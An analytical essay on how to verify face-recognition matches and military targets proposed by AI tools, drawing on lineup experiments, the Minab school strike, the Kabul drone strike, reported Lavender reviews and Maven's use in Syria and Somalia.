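If participants who chose someone had picked at random, one in six (17%) would have chosen the lookalike. The lookalike drew only slightly more than 17% of choices with the two smaller galleries, but almost twice that with the largest. With the largest gallery, participants also chose someone more often, nearly as often as when the right man was in the lineup (70%).

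The results on confidence are weaker than the study's summary implies. On a scale of 1 to 10, people who chose someone gave an average confidence of 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. The largest gallery's average was significantly higher than the middle one's, but not significantly higher than the smallest's. These averages also include people who chose a filler, so they don't isolate confidence in the lookalike. When the right man was present, people who chose someone averaged 7.5. The results don't show that people became less sure as the lookalikes became more convincing, so investigators still shouldn't treat a witness's confidence as protection against a lookalike.

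The witness isn't an independent check because the software selected the suspect for looking like the person she remembers. She saw the bomb-maker's face, and the camera recorded the same face. If the search returns an innocent man who resembles the picture, he will probably resemble her memory too. Her "yes" is then based partly on the same resemblance that put him in the lineup. Hiding the software's verdict from her can't prevent this, because it would happen even if nobody hinted at who the suspect was.

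A larger gallery can make a lineup much weaker evidence. Participants chose the right man in 55% of the lineups that included him. They were about 6.7 times as likely to choose a guilty suspect as an innocent lookalike with the smallest gallery, but only 2.7 times as likely with the largest. If a match had a 31% chance of being right before the lineup, the villager's choice would raise that to about 75% with the smallest gallery and 55% with the largest. An investigator who used the smallest gallery's figure for a suspect from a large gallery would be far too confident in the match.

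These numbers come from students who had studied photographs rather than witnessed a crime, and all the photographs showed Black men. The experiment used only eight suspects, so one very convincing lookalike could have affected the results. Argueta and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in practice because real galleries are much larger. Police searched about 49 million photographs in the case that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest. Their prediction is plausible, but the experiment can't show how much worse the problem would be.

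Having a trained examiner choose from the software's list wouldn't remove the problem, since all the leading candidates in a large gallery tend to look like the person sought. Better fillers might help. The fillers in the experiment ranked 21st to 25th in similarity, so the lookalike from the largest gallery resembled the right man much more than they did. Fillers as similar as the lookalike would spread the mistaken choices over more people, but also make it harder for the witness to recognise the right man.

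The arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit shows how an error in a face search can carry over to a witness. The search returned an old booking photograph of her. Police then put a different old photograph of her in a lineup, although they could have used a newer one, and the victim picked her out. Woodruff was eight months pregnant at the time, but the victim's description of the culprit didn't mention a pregnancy. The charges were later dismissed. Indiana now requires police to have other evidence before they put a suspect found by face recognition in a lineup.

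A villager could still provide independent evidence if she knows something the camera didn't record. She might remember the bomb-maker's voice or a missing finger, or she might have lived next door to him for years. Investigators should ask for her description before showing her any pictures, because afterwards she may describe the face she has just chosen.

### Setting up the second check

At the checkpoint, the simplest arrangement is to send both photographs to a second reviewer somewhere else. Like the first reviewer, she shouldn't see the score or the recommended action. She also shouldn't know his verdict or the name on the watchlist. The software can remove any frame or file name that shows which picture came from a watchlist of bomb-makers. She doesn't need to know why the man is wanted, but she does need to know how old the stored photograph is, because that helps her judge whether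 a difference matters.

If the second reviewer sees only matches that the first one accepted, she will soon work out that every pair has already received a "yes", even if the verdict is hidden. As Ulery and colleagues point out, a check is blind only if it includes cases with different first verdicts. One solution is to send her all 145 alerts instead of the 51 that the soldier accepted. This nearly triples her work, but it also gives her a chance to accept some of the 15 true alerts that he rejected.

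Those 145 pairs still all come from the software, so the commander should mix in pairs known not to match. They must be close lookalikes, since reviewers would quickly recognise easy pairs as tests and stop thinking about them. The mix also needs some known matches. Edakoth and colleagues placed one true match among every four pairs so that reviewers wouldn't get used to answering "different". Reviewers should know that any batch may contain no true match, because some of the firearms examiners in the 2023 test assumed there had to be one. Planted pairs need a hidden label, and the system has to remove them before anything reaches the lieutenant, or a test could end in a real detention.

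The planted pairs can also be used to measure r. Suppose two reviewers each accept 42 of 200 known non-matches, or 21%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both accept about nine of the same pairs. If they both accept 25, the correlation is about 0.5, and the second reviewer catches only about half as many of the first reviewer's mistakes as the commander may expect. This calculation has to use only non-matches, because in a mixed batch two excellent reviewers will agree most of the time simply because they are both right.

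The reviewers should also have separate chains of command, so that neither writes the other's performance reports or depends on the other for assignments. After the Mayfield case, one outside expert worried that a junior verifier might not feel able to disagree with a supervisor. The second examiner in that case was a retired contractor who didn't depend on the first for anything, and he still confirmed the match. Separation therefore doesn't guarantee that an error will be caught, but it at least makes it safer for a reviewer to disagree. A shared review desk for several checkpoints could provide this separation, and its reviewers wouldn't need to know which soldier had sent a picture. The desk would need a reliable radio link, and a patrol without one should record that only one person has checked the match.

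Each reviewer should describe the new photograph before opening the watchlist photograph. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General recommended this for fingerprints, to keep examiners from reading features of the clear print into the unclear one. At the checkpoint, the reviewer might note attached earlobes and a scar over the left eye, and mark anything too blurred to judge. If she notices a mole only after seeing it in the watchlist photograph, the record will show that.

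Both reviewers should then enter their verdicts before they speak to each other. If they talk first, the more senior or more confident one may decide for both, and the record will not show it. Discussion afterwards can still be useful, because one may have noticed something the other missed.

When reviewers disagree, someone should find out exactly why, and a new reviewer who hasn't committed to an answer should examine the pictures without hearing those reasons. The FBI did neither in April 2004. If the dispute is about the picture itself, such as whether a dark line is a scar or a shadow, a third opinion on the same picture probably won't settle it. While the traveller is still at the checkpoint, the soldiers can instead look at his face or take another photograph in better light.

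## Checking the identification against other sources

Two reviewers working independently will still make the same mistake if both rely on a watchlist entry that is wrong. For example, if a clerk attached a bomb-maker's name to a photograph of his neighbour, and the neighbour is later photographed getting off a bus, both reviewers will correctly conclude that the pictures show the same man, but they will identify him as the bomb-maker. Adding more reviewers would not catch the error, because they would only compare the pictures and not check whether the clerk attached the right name.

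This limits what repeated checks of the face can achieve. Suppose again that nine of the 45 true alerts come from wrong entries, and that the reviewers err independently of one another and as often as the untrained volunteers did. After one reviewer, the soldiers have good grounds to hold 47% of the people accepted. That share rises to 66% after two reviewers and 75% after three. It can never pass 80%, however many reviewers the army adds, because reviewers accept the nine wrongly listed people as often as the other 36.

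Someone who reads the file behind each entry can catch errors that face reviewers miss. Suppose, using invented figures, that this file reader catches two in three wrong entries and rejects no correct ones. Two face reviewers and one file reader would then reach about 74%, almost the same as three face reviewers. But they would keep 16 of the 36 people who belong on the list, rather than 11, because each face review rejects a third of the remaining true matches.

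The file reader has five questions to answer about the traveller:

| Question | Where she can look | An answer that should stop the detention |
|---|---|---|
| How old is each record? | The dates of the photograph, the original report and the last review | Nobody has reviewed the entry since a court cleared him |
| Who made it, and from what? | The original recording, document or interview | Three reports all repeat the same informer |
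| Does a source outside the system agree? | His papers, his employer, people who know him | A hospital admitted him the day before the bombing and kept him for a week |
| Does his name settle his status? | Evidence of what he did | He sold wire to a member and never joined |
| Is this the person here now? | A fingerprint, a scar, his own account | The fingerprints belong to someone else |

The reviewer needs a date for each entry in a file, because a file updated yesterday may contain a new address and a ten-year-old accusation. She also needs to know who first supplied the information, because copies of one claim can look like independent confirmation. If an informer's claim goes into an army report, and a police file and the watchlist both repeat it, she will find three matching records that all come from the same informer.

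Outside sources can be wrong too. An employer may lie to protect the traveller, or a neighbour to get rid of him. A separate source is useful because its errors have different causes from the file's, so when the two disagree, the soldiers have a reason to wait and find out why. They shouldn't automatically believe the most recent source.

### The school in Minab

In the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the attackers hit the building they had chosen but were wrong about what it was. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes a UN fact-finding mission's conclusion that the school building "was the intended point of impact". Soldiers make the same kind of error when identifying people if they correctly recognise a man from an old file but don't know that he left the armed group years ago.

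The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what went wrong, based on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* gives the same main findings and credits them to Bloomberg News, so the two stories should count as one source.

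The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that a wall between the school and the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. According to the Los Angeles Times, workers seem to have finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

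At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop its targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that staff reviewed the building several times after that but nobody updated the database, so it still listed the site as a naval facility.

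That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The problem also goes beyond one site in Iran. In the mid-2010s, some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

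In early 2026, staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, loaded the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff plan strikes. The site then appeared among the targets recommended for the first day.

Staff had at least three more chances to find the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but it is unclear whether anyone did at Minab. Commanders can also order target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting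 on the first day of a campaign. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used the vetting procedure.

The third chance was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm, who map where civilians are around a target and look for less dangerous ways to strike it. Such reviews had become routine, though never compulsory. The Pentagon had since cut Central Command's team of specialists from ten people to one and decided not to involve such teams in planning. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. The officials who described the investigation don't know whether a review would have raised doubts.

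News reports often blame old pictures, and The Decoder cites the New York Times for the claim that the imagery was seven years old. Imagery that old at the time of the strike would date from early 2019, when the wall was at least two years old and the playground had its markings. If the date is right and the image covered the school, it should have shown that the site had changed. In that case, the larger failure was that reviewers started from the label "naval facility" and looked for reasons to keep it, or didn't look closely at that part of the compound. They might have treated a newer picture the same way.

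A reviewer who hadn't seen the label could have exposed the error by comparing a recent commercial satellite image with one from 2012 and describing what had changed. An internet search might also have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. An analyst's 2019 note already contained the correct identification. The military needed a way to get that correction to the people who chose targets more than it needed additional intelligence about Minab.

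A link to the military doesn't settle whether a person or building is a military target. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quotes the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand, who said the school was for the children of Guard naval personnel. Even if she is right, a seven-year-old whose father serves in the navy is a civilian. A system that classifies people by their relatives and contacts could make the same error about a person that the planners made about the building.

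Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, while YAC News reports that the UN mission counted at least 156. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributes a count of 156 to Minab's prosecutor and 157, including 123 children, to independent investigators. The prosecutor's breakdown, which includes 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, adds up to only 155. In March, Livingstone reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gave 168 students and 14 teachers, which may count the teachers twice. At the time, Zand objected that only Iranian government sources had confirmed any figure.

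### What officials have established so far

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March 2026 under a general from outside Central Command. People who knew the preliminary findings told the New York Times that Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which also runs MIDB. ARY News, relaying this, prematurely added that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility. According to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026), the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told a congressional committee in May only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility.

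In a report published on 17 September, the UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the United States had not met its legal duty to do everything feasible to verify the target. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission considered the school "clearly identifiable" as civilian and inferred recklessness partly from public statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

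The mission asked the US government for information and got no answer, so it worked from interviews, images, videos and remains of weapons. These are good evidence of what anyone could have seen at the site, but they can't show which American reviewer looked at what. The public still depends on the anonymous officials for that.

Those officials said the Pentagon's own report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official called the investigation "ongoing". Members of Congress were trying to force its release. One provision would require the Pentagon to send the report to a House committee within 30 days of completing it, but this would have little effect while the Pentagon says the work isn't complete. No release had been reported by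 early December 2026.

### Whether AI made the failure likelier

People disagree about how much AI had to do with it. Albergotti, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, argues that people were to blame rather than AI. The military would have chosen a fixed site like this one from a list that analysts compiled over decades, whereas it uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts either missed the new walls or saw them and failed to correct the list. He thinks software would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can process far more material, including public listings.

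The officials from the Pentagon's investigation agree that the record was out of date but partly blame how people used the software. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets, which left less time to check them. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information or contradictions in the intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why the staff expected this.

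Palantir denies that checking the records was Maven's job. A spokesperson told reporters that the company isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people who know the contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract provides. The records would have gone unchecked if the staff thought the software was checking them and the company thought the staff were.

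The two readings are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Albergotti is right that AI didn't produce the false record, which was out of date years before the war, and that several slower reviews by people had failed to correct it. But he wrote in March, before the officials described how much staff had relied on Maven. He also argues that AI could have found the school, but this doesn't address the officials' point about that reliance, because nobody is known to have run such a check.

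It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. Planners using older methods would have prepared fewer targets and might have spent more time on each. They might still have targeted the site, since the Guard's navy was high on their list. The hurry came from a political decision, although software made that decision possible to carry out. On the available evidence, the error would not have happened without old data and unconnected databases, and haste and misplaced trust in Maven probably made people less likely to catch it. The Pentagon's report could change that judgement if it shows that the staff responsible for this site hadn't relied on the software.

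Accounts of what the AI did also differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic and run inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. Neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, criticizes the people as well as the tools. He told reporters there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. Requiring more checks won't help much if an army has too few people who know how to do them.

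### Mistranslated and misfiled records

Records can also be wrong from the start. In February 2025 the Associated Press published an investigation into Israel's use of American AI products in Gaza. The military used software to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, then matched them with its own targeting systems. An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters about two errors he had caught.

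One translation error involved an Arabic word that can mean a payment or the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade. The software chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking the translation didn't notice at first. People who had been talking about money could have ended up on target lists. An officer said he happened to be there and saw the problem.

The human check failed here even though it was the right kind of check, which suggests that how the checker works matters as much as who the checker is. Someone who reads a fluent Hebrew sentence about a grenade launcher has little reason to question it. An Arabic speaker who listens to the original call before seeing the translation would hear two people discussing a debt, but reviewers in a hurry can easily skip this extra step.

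The other error involved a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic. The system had attached it to several people's profiles as a sign that they might be militants. It listed at least 1,000 school students due to sit final exams in one part of Gaza. According to the officer, the spreadsheet was the only incriminating item in those people's files.

Adding more reviewers of the profiles might not have helped, because each would have seen the same attachment under the same heading. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet and read the column titles might have understood it at once. If the contents were unclear, the students' ages or the education authority's exam timetable would have clarified them. The officer's account has not been independently confirmed, and the two errors that were caught don't show how many others reached a target list. The Israeli military says that analysts examine targets independently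 and that AI makes its intelligence more accurate.

Another Israeli officer said that software might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, although somebody else lives there. This can happen even when every record is right. The property register would confirm the owner's name, and so would his phone contract if he never changed the address. Only evidence about who is in the house now, such as recent observation or a neighbour's account, would help.

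### The Kabul strike of 2021

New evidence doesn't prevent mistakes when reviewers have already decided what it means. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the airport. Analysts had received intelligence that another attack might involve a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in the city.

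American personnel watched one such car for about eight hours. They saw the driver stop at a building they had linked to the Islamic State group and saw men load containers, which they took for explosives. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and journalists later found he had been carrying water home. The Pentagon at first defended the strike and admitted the mistake about three weeks later.

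Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, led the official inquiry. He found no violation of the law and blamed errors in carrying out the operation, poor communication, and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. Once the observers believed they were following a bomber, every stop and container seemed to support that belief.

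Having many people involved was therefore less of a safeguard than it appeared. They had live video instead of an old record, but they all started from the same belief, and the video couldn't show what was inside the containers. In eight hours of watching, they saw many things that fit an aid worker's ordinary day as well as a bomber's. To strengthen the case against him, they needed to see something a bomber would do but an aid worker wouldn't.

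Said recommended placing a "red team" with those who prepare such strikes to challenge their conclusions. Such a team could have asked what else the containers might hold. But a red team that watches only the same video can suggest another explanation but cannot confirm it. Confirmation required new information from outside the operation. A list of aid organisations' premises might have explained one of the stops, and Ahmadi's employer could have explained his job and his deliveries.

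The observers didn't know his name, had few people left on the ground and feared an attack at any moment, so calling the right aid organisation may not have been practical. These limits don't make the video better evidence, but they are a reason to ask aid groups for their addresses and vehicle details before a crisis, when staff can do so without revealing an operation. Said's review also found that a child was visible in the footage about two minutes before the launch, although he thought observers could easily miss this in real time. Someone whose only job was to look for civilians, and who didn't know what the others believed about the car, might have had a better chance of noticing the child.

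### When software counts as a separate source

Software could have compared the Minab coordinates with public maps in seconds. Some targeting experts now propose having a program check each proposed target against services such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person. For identifying people, the equivalent would be to compare a watchlist with court judgments, lists of prisoners and records of deaths.

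Suppose, using invented figures, that planners propose 1,000 targets, ten of which are really schools, clinics or homes. The software flags eight of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, for instance because a map still shows a shop that closed years ago. Staff then have about 58 targets to examine closely. Only two of the 942 unflagged targets are wrong, so the error rate among them is about one in 470, compared with one in 100 on the original list. That would be a large gain for little work, provided that staff actually examine the 58 and can take them off the list.

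Nearly all of this benefit depends on giving the program data from outside the military's own database. If it could only reread that database, it would catch far fewer of the ten errors. The Minab entry may have been internally consistent, with a naval label, naval coordinates and an old description of a naval compound. A program can only find contradictions between records it can access, so it would miss a conflicting note stored in a tool it can't read.

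After the strike, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the work. The person said it had already caught some anomalies, but there are no published error rates, and the claim comes from someone close to the work. The tool may be useful. A buyer should still ask which sources it reads that the original analysts did not, because without new sources it can only review the same evidence more carefully.

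A second AI model doesn't count as a second source. If one language model summarises an intercepted call and another checks the summary, both may accept the same bad translation. Giving the second model the original audio would help, although two models with similar training may get the same word wrong. Like a human reviewer, the second model should also work without seeing the first model's conclusion.

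Public maps also have faults. Volunteers and businesses supply many of the labels, different services may copy each other, and some places in poor or closed countries don't appear at all. Armed groups could also label a barracks as a school once they knew that attackers checked. If a map shows a school, staff should delay the strike and look at recent images. If it shows no label, they have learned very little and haven't confirmed that the building is military. Likewise, they shouldn't conclude that a traveller is guilty because he is missing from a list of acquittals.

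Enemies could exploit a rule that a civilian label triggers a closer look by falsely labeling military sites, but the label would only prompt the extra check, and analysts could still find vehicles, guards or antennas in current images. A day's delay for that check is usually acceptable for a fixed building on a years-old list, but it is harder to accept for a man who is about to drive away.

Staff should run the comparison when a name or place first enters the list and again shortly before anyone acts on it. The Minab entry was probably correct when somebody wrote it, and a check in 2012 would have passed it. Whoever finds an error must also be able to correct the record, and the system should then alert everyone who has copied the old entry. Otherwise a traveller may be cleared at one checkpoint, but the next patrol's device will still flag him.

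## When reviewers approve instead of checking, and how to detect it

Up-to-date files and a second reviewer in another building protect nobody if both reviewers press "approve" without looking at the evidence. Reviewers can start doing this gradually, without anyone ordering it, and it won't show in the paperwork.

### What Israeli officers said about Lavender

The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Lavender, the disputed Israeli system for proposing targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, reported on it for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, using six Israeli intelligence officers as sources. According to a reprint by Progressive Hub, the officers had served in the war in Gaza and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

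The officers said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many suspicious characteristics a person had. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 people. Fortune (2024) relays these claims but could not verify them. It adds that the dataset behind the scores included some civil defence workers.

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* reports that early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists. They didn't have to find out why the software had chosen someone or read the raw intelligence. Longreads (2024) quotes one source who said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male. Wolf explains that if the target was a woman, officers reportedly assumed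 the system had made a mistake, because they knew of no female operatives.

The sources put the system's error rate at about 10%. If this means that one in ten people on the list was not a militant, a list of 37,000 contained 3,700 mistakes. Even if half of those 3,700 were women and officers rejected every one, 1,850 civilian men would remain, about 5% of the shortened list. A male civil defence worker would pass a check of the target's sex as easily as a male militant, even if a second or third officer repeated it.

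The officers also said the checks were short because the list was long and most people on it were of little importance. The length of the list explains the haste, but the targets' low importance is a reason for more care. Letting a minor militant go does less harm than letting a commander go, while killing a civilian by mistake is equally bad in both cases, so an attack on a minor militant requires more certainty.

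The Israeli military denied the report on the day it appeared. The Washington Times (2024) quotes a statement that the military uses no AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reproduces a reply to the Guardian in which the military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". The military says analysts examine each target independently. UPI (2024) reported that a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of the software again four days later.

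The military did not dispute that the tool exists, according to a CNN report relayed by ThePrint. The dispute is about whether a high score was enough to put someone on a target list, and how carefully anyone looked at the case afterwards. Both sides could be describing the same software, since a database can store scores, and even the same written procedure, since a rule that analysts must examine each target doesn't set how long they must spend. Colleagues may also have spent hours on the file before the 20-second check, although the officers' account suggests otherwise.

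Records of how long reviewers kept each file open, what they read and how many proposals they rejected could settle much of this. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, argues more generally that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. Its author had earlier argued that AI played a more limited role in Israeli targeting, but the reports on Lavender challenged many of his assumptions. He concluded that the evidence pointed to speed more than accuracy.

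Later work has criticized the data more than it has added evidence about the reviewers. In September, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the claim that the proposals contained errors, but it doesn't show how many of them the analysts caught. The allegation about 20 seconds still rests mainly on the officers who spoke to Abraham.

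### How much time a careful check takes

Suppose planners propose 1,000 targets in a day. If two people each spend half an hour on every target, the review takes 1,000 working hours, or 125 eight-hour shifts. One officer who looks at each target for 20 seconds can approve the whole list in under six hours, less than a single shift.

Reported figures from two wars both come to hundreds of targets a day, recommended in one case and struck in the other. The Lieber Institute, relaying the +972 investigation, reports that Lavender generated at least 37,000 recommendations within six weeks, or about 880 a day. The only total for the American campaign in Iran comes from a weak source, a Russian report that cites The Atlantic. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) says the Pentagon claimed 13,000 targets struck in the first weeks. If "first weeks" means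 four, which is a guess, that is about 460 a day.

| Workload | One 20-second look at each | Two half-hour checks of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in one day | 5.6 hours | 1,000 hours (125 shifts) |
| 37,000 people in six weeks | 4.9 hours a day | 880 hours a day (110 shifts) |
| 13,000 targets in four weeks | 2.6 hours a day | 460 hours a day (58 shifts) |

The rows cover different things. Lavender's list consisted of people, while many of the targets in Iran were buildings or equipment, and the American total covers targets that forces struck, though staff may have reviewed more. Even so, a state that can strike hundreds of targets a day can probably find 58 or 125 people to check them, if it trains the reviewers beforehand. According to the same report, 10,000 military personnel are at the base in Qatar that houses Central Command's forward headquarters. But few of them are analysts,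 and analysts are hard to train quickly.

Planners can also spread the work out. If they finish a list of 1,000 fixed sites a week before a campaign, 18 reviewers a day can give each site its two half-hour checks before it starts. Each site would then need only a short final look for recent changes. Reviewers can't check in advance a man who appears on a camera and may leave within minutes, so they should check the fixed sites early enough to be free when he appears.

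The number of proposals usually grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. Twenty reviewers working eight hours each have 9,600 minutes in total. If software raises the number of proposals from 100 a day to 1,000, the time available for each falls from 96 minutes to under ten. If the reviewers try to finish the list, their checks will get shorter even if nobody orders it.

Some officers see the time reviewers take as the problem to solve. Abraham reports that the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 published a book under a pen name in 2021 that argued for a machine that would generate thousands of potential targets. The book describes a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Software that finds targets faster makes the approval bottleneck worse, and an army can respond by hiring more reviewers, limiting the number of proposed targets, or shortening each review.

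On 16 September 2026, Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission examined the effects of military AI on human rights in its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Republican representative Rob Wittman had said earlier in the war that he was confident a human was in the loop.

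Wittman and the witnesses could all be right, since an officer who looks at a target for 20 seconds is in the loop. But even when software proposes targets quickly, a commander can leave the proposals in a queue until somebody has checked them, and accept that some targets will escape in the meantime.

### Why people accept what the software proposes

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts, can persist without time pressure. It appears when people compare faces after seeing the software's verdict, and in experiments on military decisions.

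Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and some received advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied how competent the adviser sounded and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

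People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overestimate how much they have. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

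The experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI and didn't train anyone, so it doesn't quite show that a one-day introduction could do more harm than good. People who had chosen to learn a little about AI may have been more enthusiastic about it from the start. But the result is a good reason for an army to test reviewers after a course instead of assuming that it made them more careful.

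The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes in identifying aircraft killed no one. Officers may check more carefully because they know the consequences of a mistake. But they may also check less carefully because they have learned to trust their equipment, their superiors want quick results, and they have to explain rejections but not approvals. An experiment with civilians cannot show which effect is larger in a particular headquarters, so the commander has to measure it there.

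### Project Maven at Barisha and in Somalia

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, began with computer vision, software that detects objects in images and video. On 18 November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, published an investigation of Maven's early use. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) begins with an attack near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019.

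While American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home from an olive press with two friends about 300 metres away. Most American surveillance was trained on the compound, but Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results of a second review.

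There was a vehicle, so the software's detection seems to have been correct. Somebody then had to decide whether the people in it were a threat, and checking the detection again could only have confirmed that the object was a car. It isn't known how long the commander had or what else he knew. With a raid under way and an unexplained vehicle near his soldiers, he may have thought he couldn't wait, so the case isn't clear evidence of automation bias. It does show how a correct detection can lead to a wrong decision at the next step.

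For Somalia, there are numbers as well. Maven arrived there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on the programme Shabibi draws on. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures that The Intercept published:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
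| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row comes from dividing the figures above it. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to a higher toll per strike. Because the totals are small, a few very deadly strikes could account for much of the change per strike.

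Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of "active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explained in an earlier article that this removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could now kill anyone they judged to be a member of the armed group al-Shabab, not only people they judged to be a threat to the United States. Lower-ranking officers could also approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors.

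These changes could explain the whole increase without Maven. They also make the two periods hard to compare, because about nine months of the period before Maven already fell under the looser rules. Comparing those nine months with the nine that followed would be more informative, because the rules were similar but Maven was in use only in the later months. Even then, nobody outside the military knows which strikes the software contributed to. The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is true of the timing but can suggest a cause that the investigation doesn't establish. According to Bot Mutiny, the article itself says that it is almost impossible to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

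Shabibi's more cautious finding is that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, although its supporters claim that it makes targeting more accurate. A Palantir spokesperson, answering questions about the investigation, credited Maven's "superior technology" with protecting civilians in war, but the summary of the reply gives no figures.

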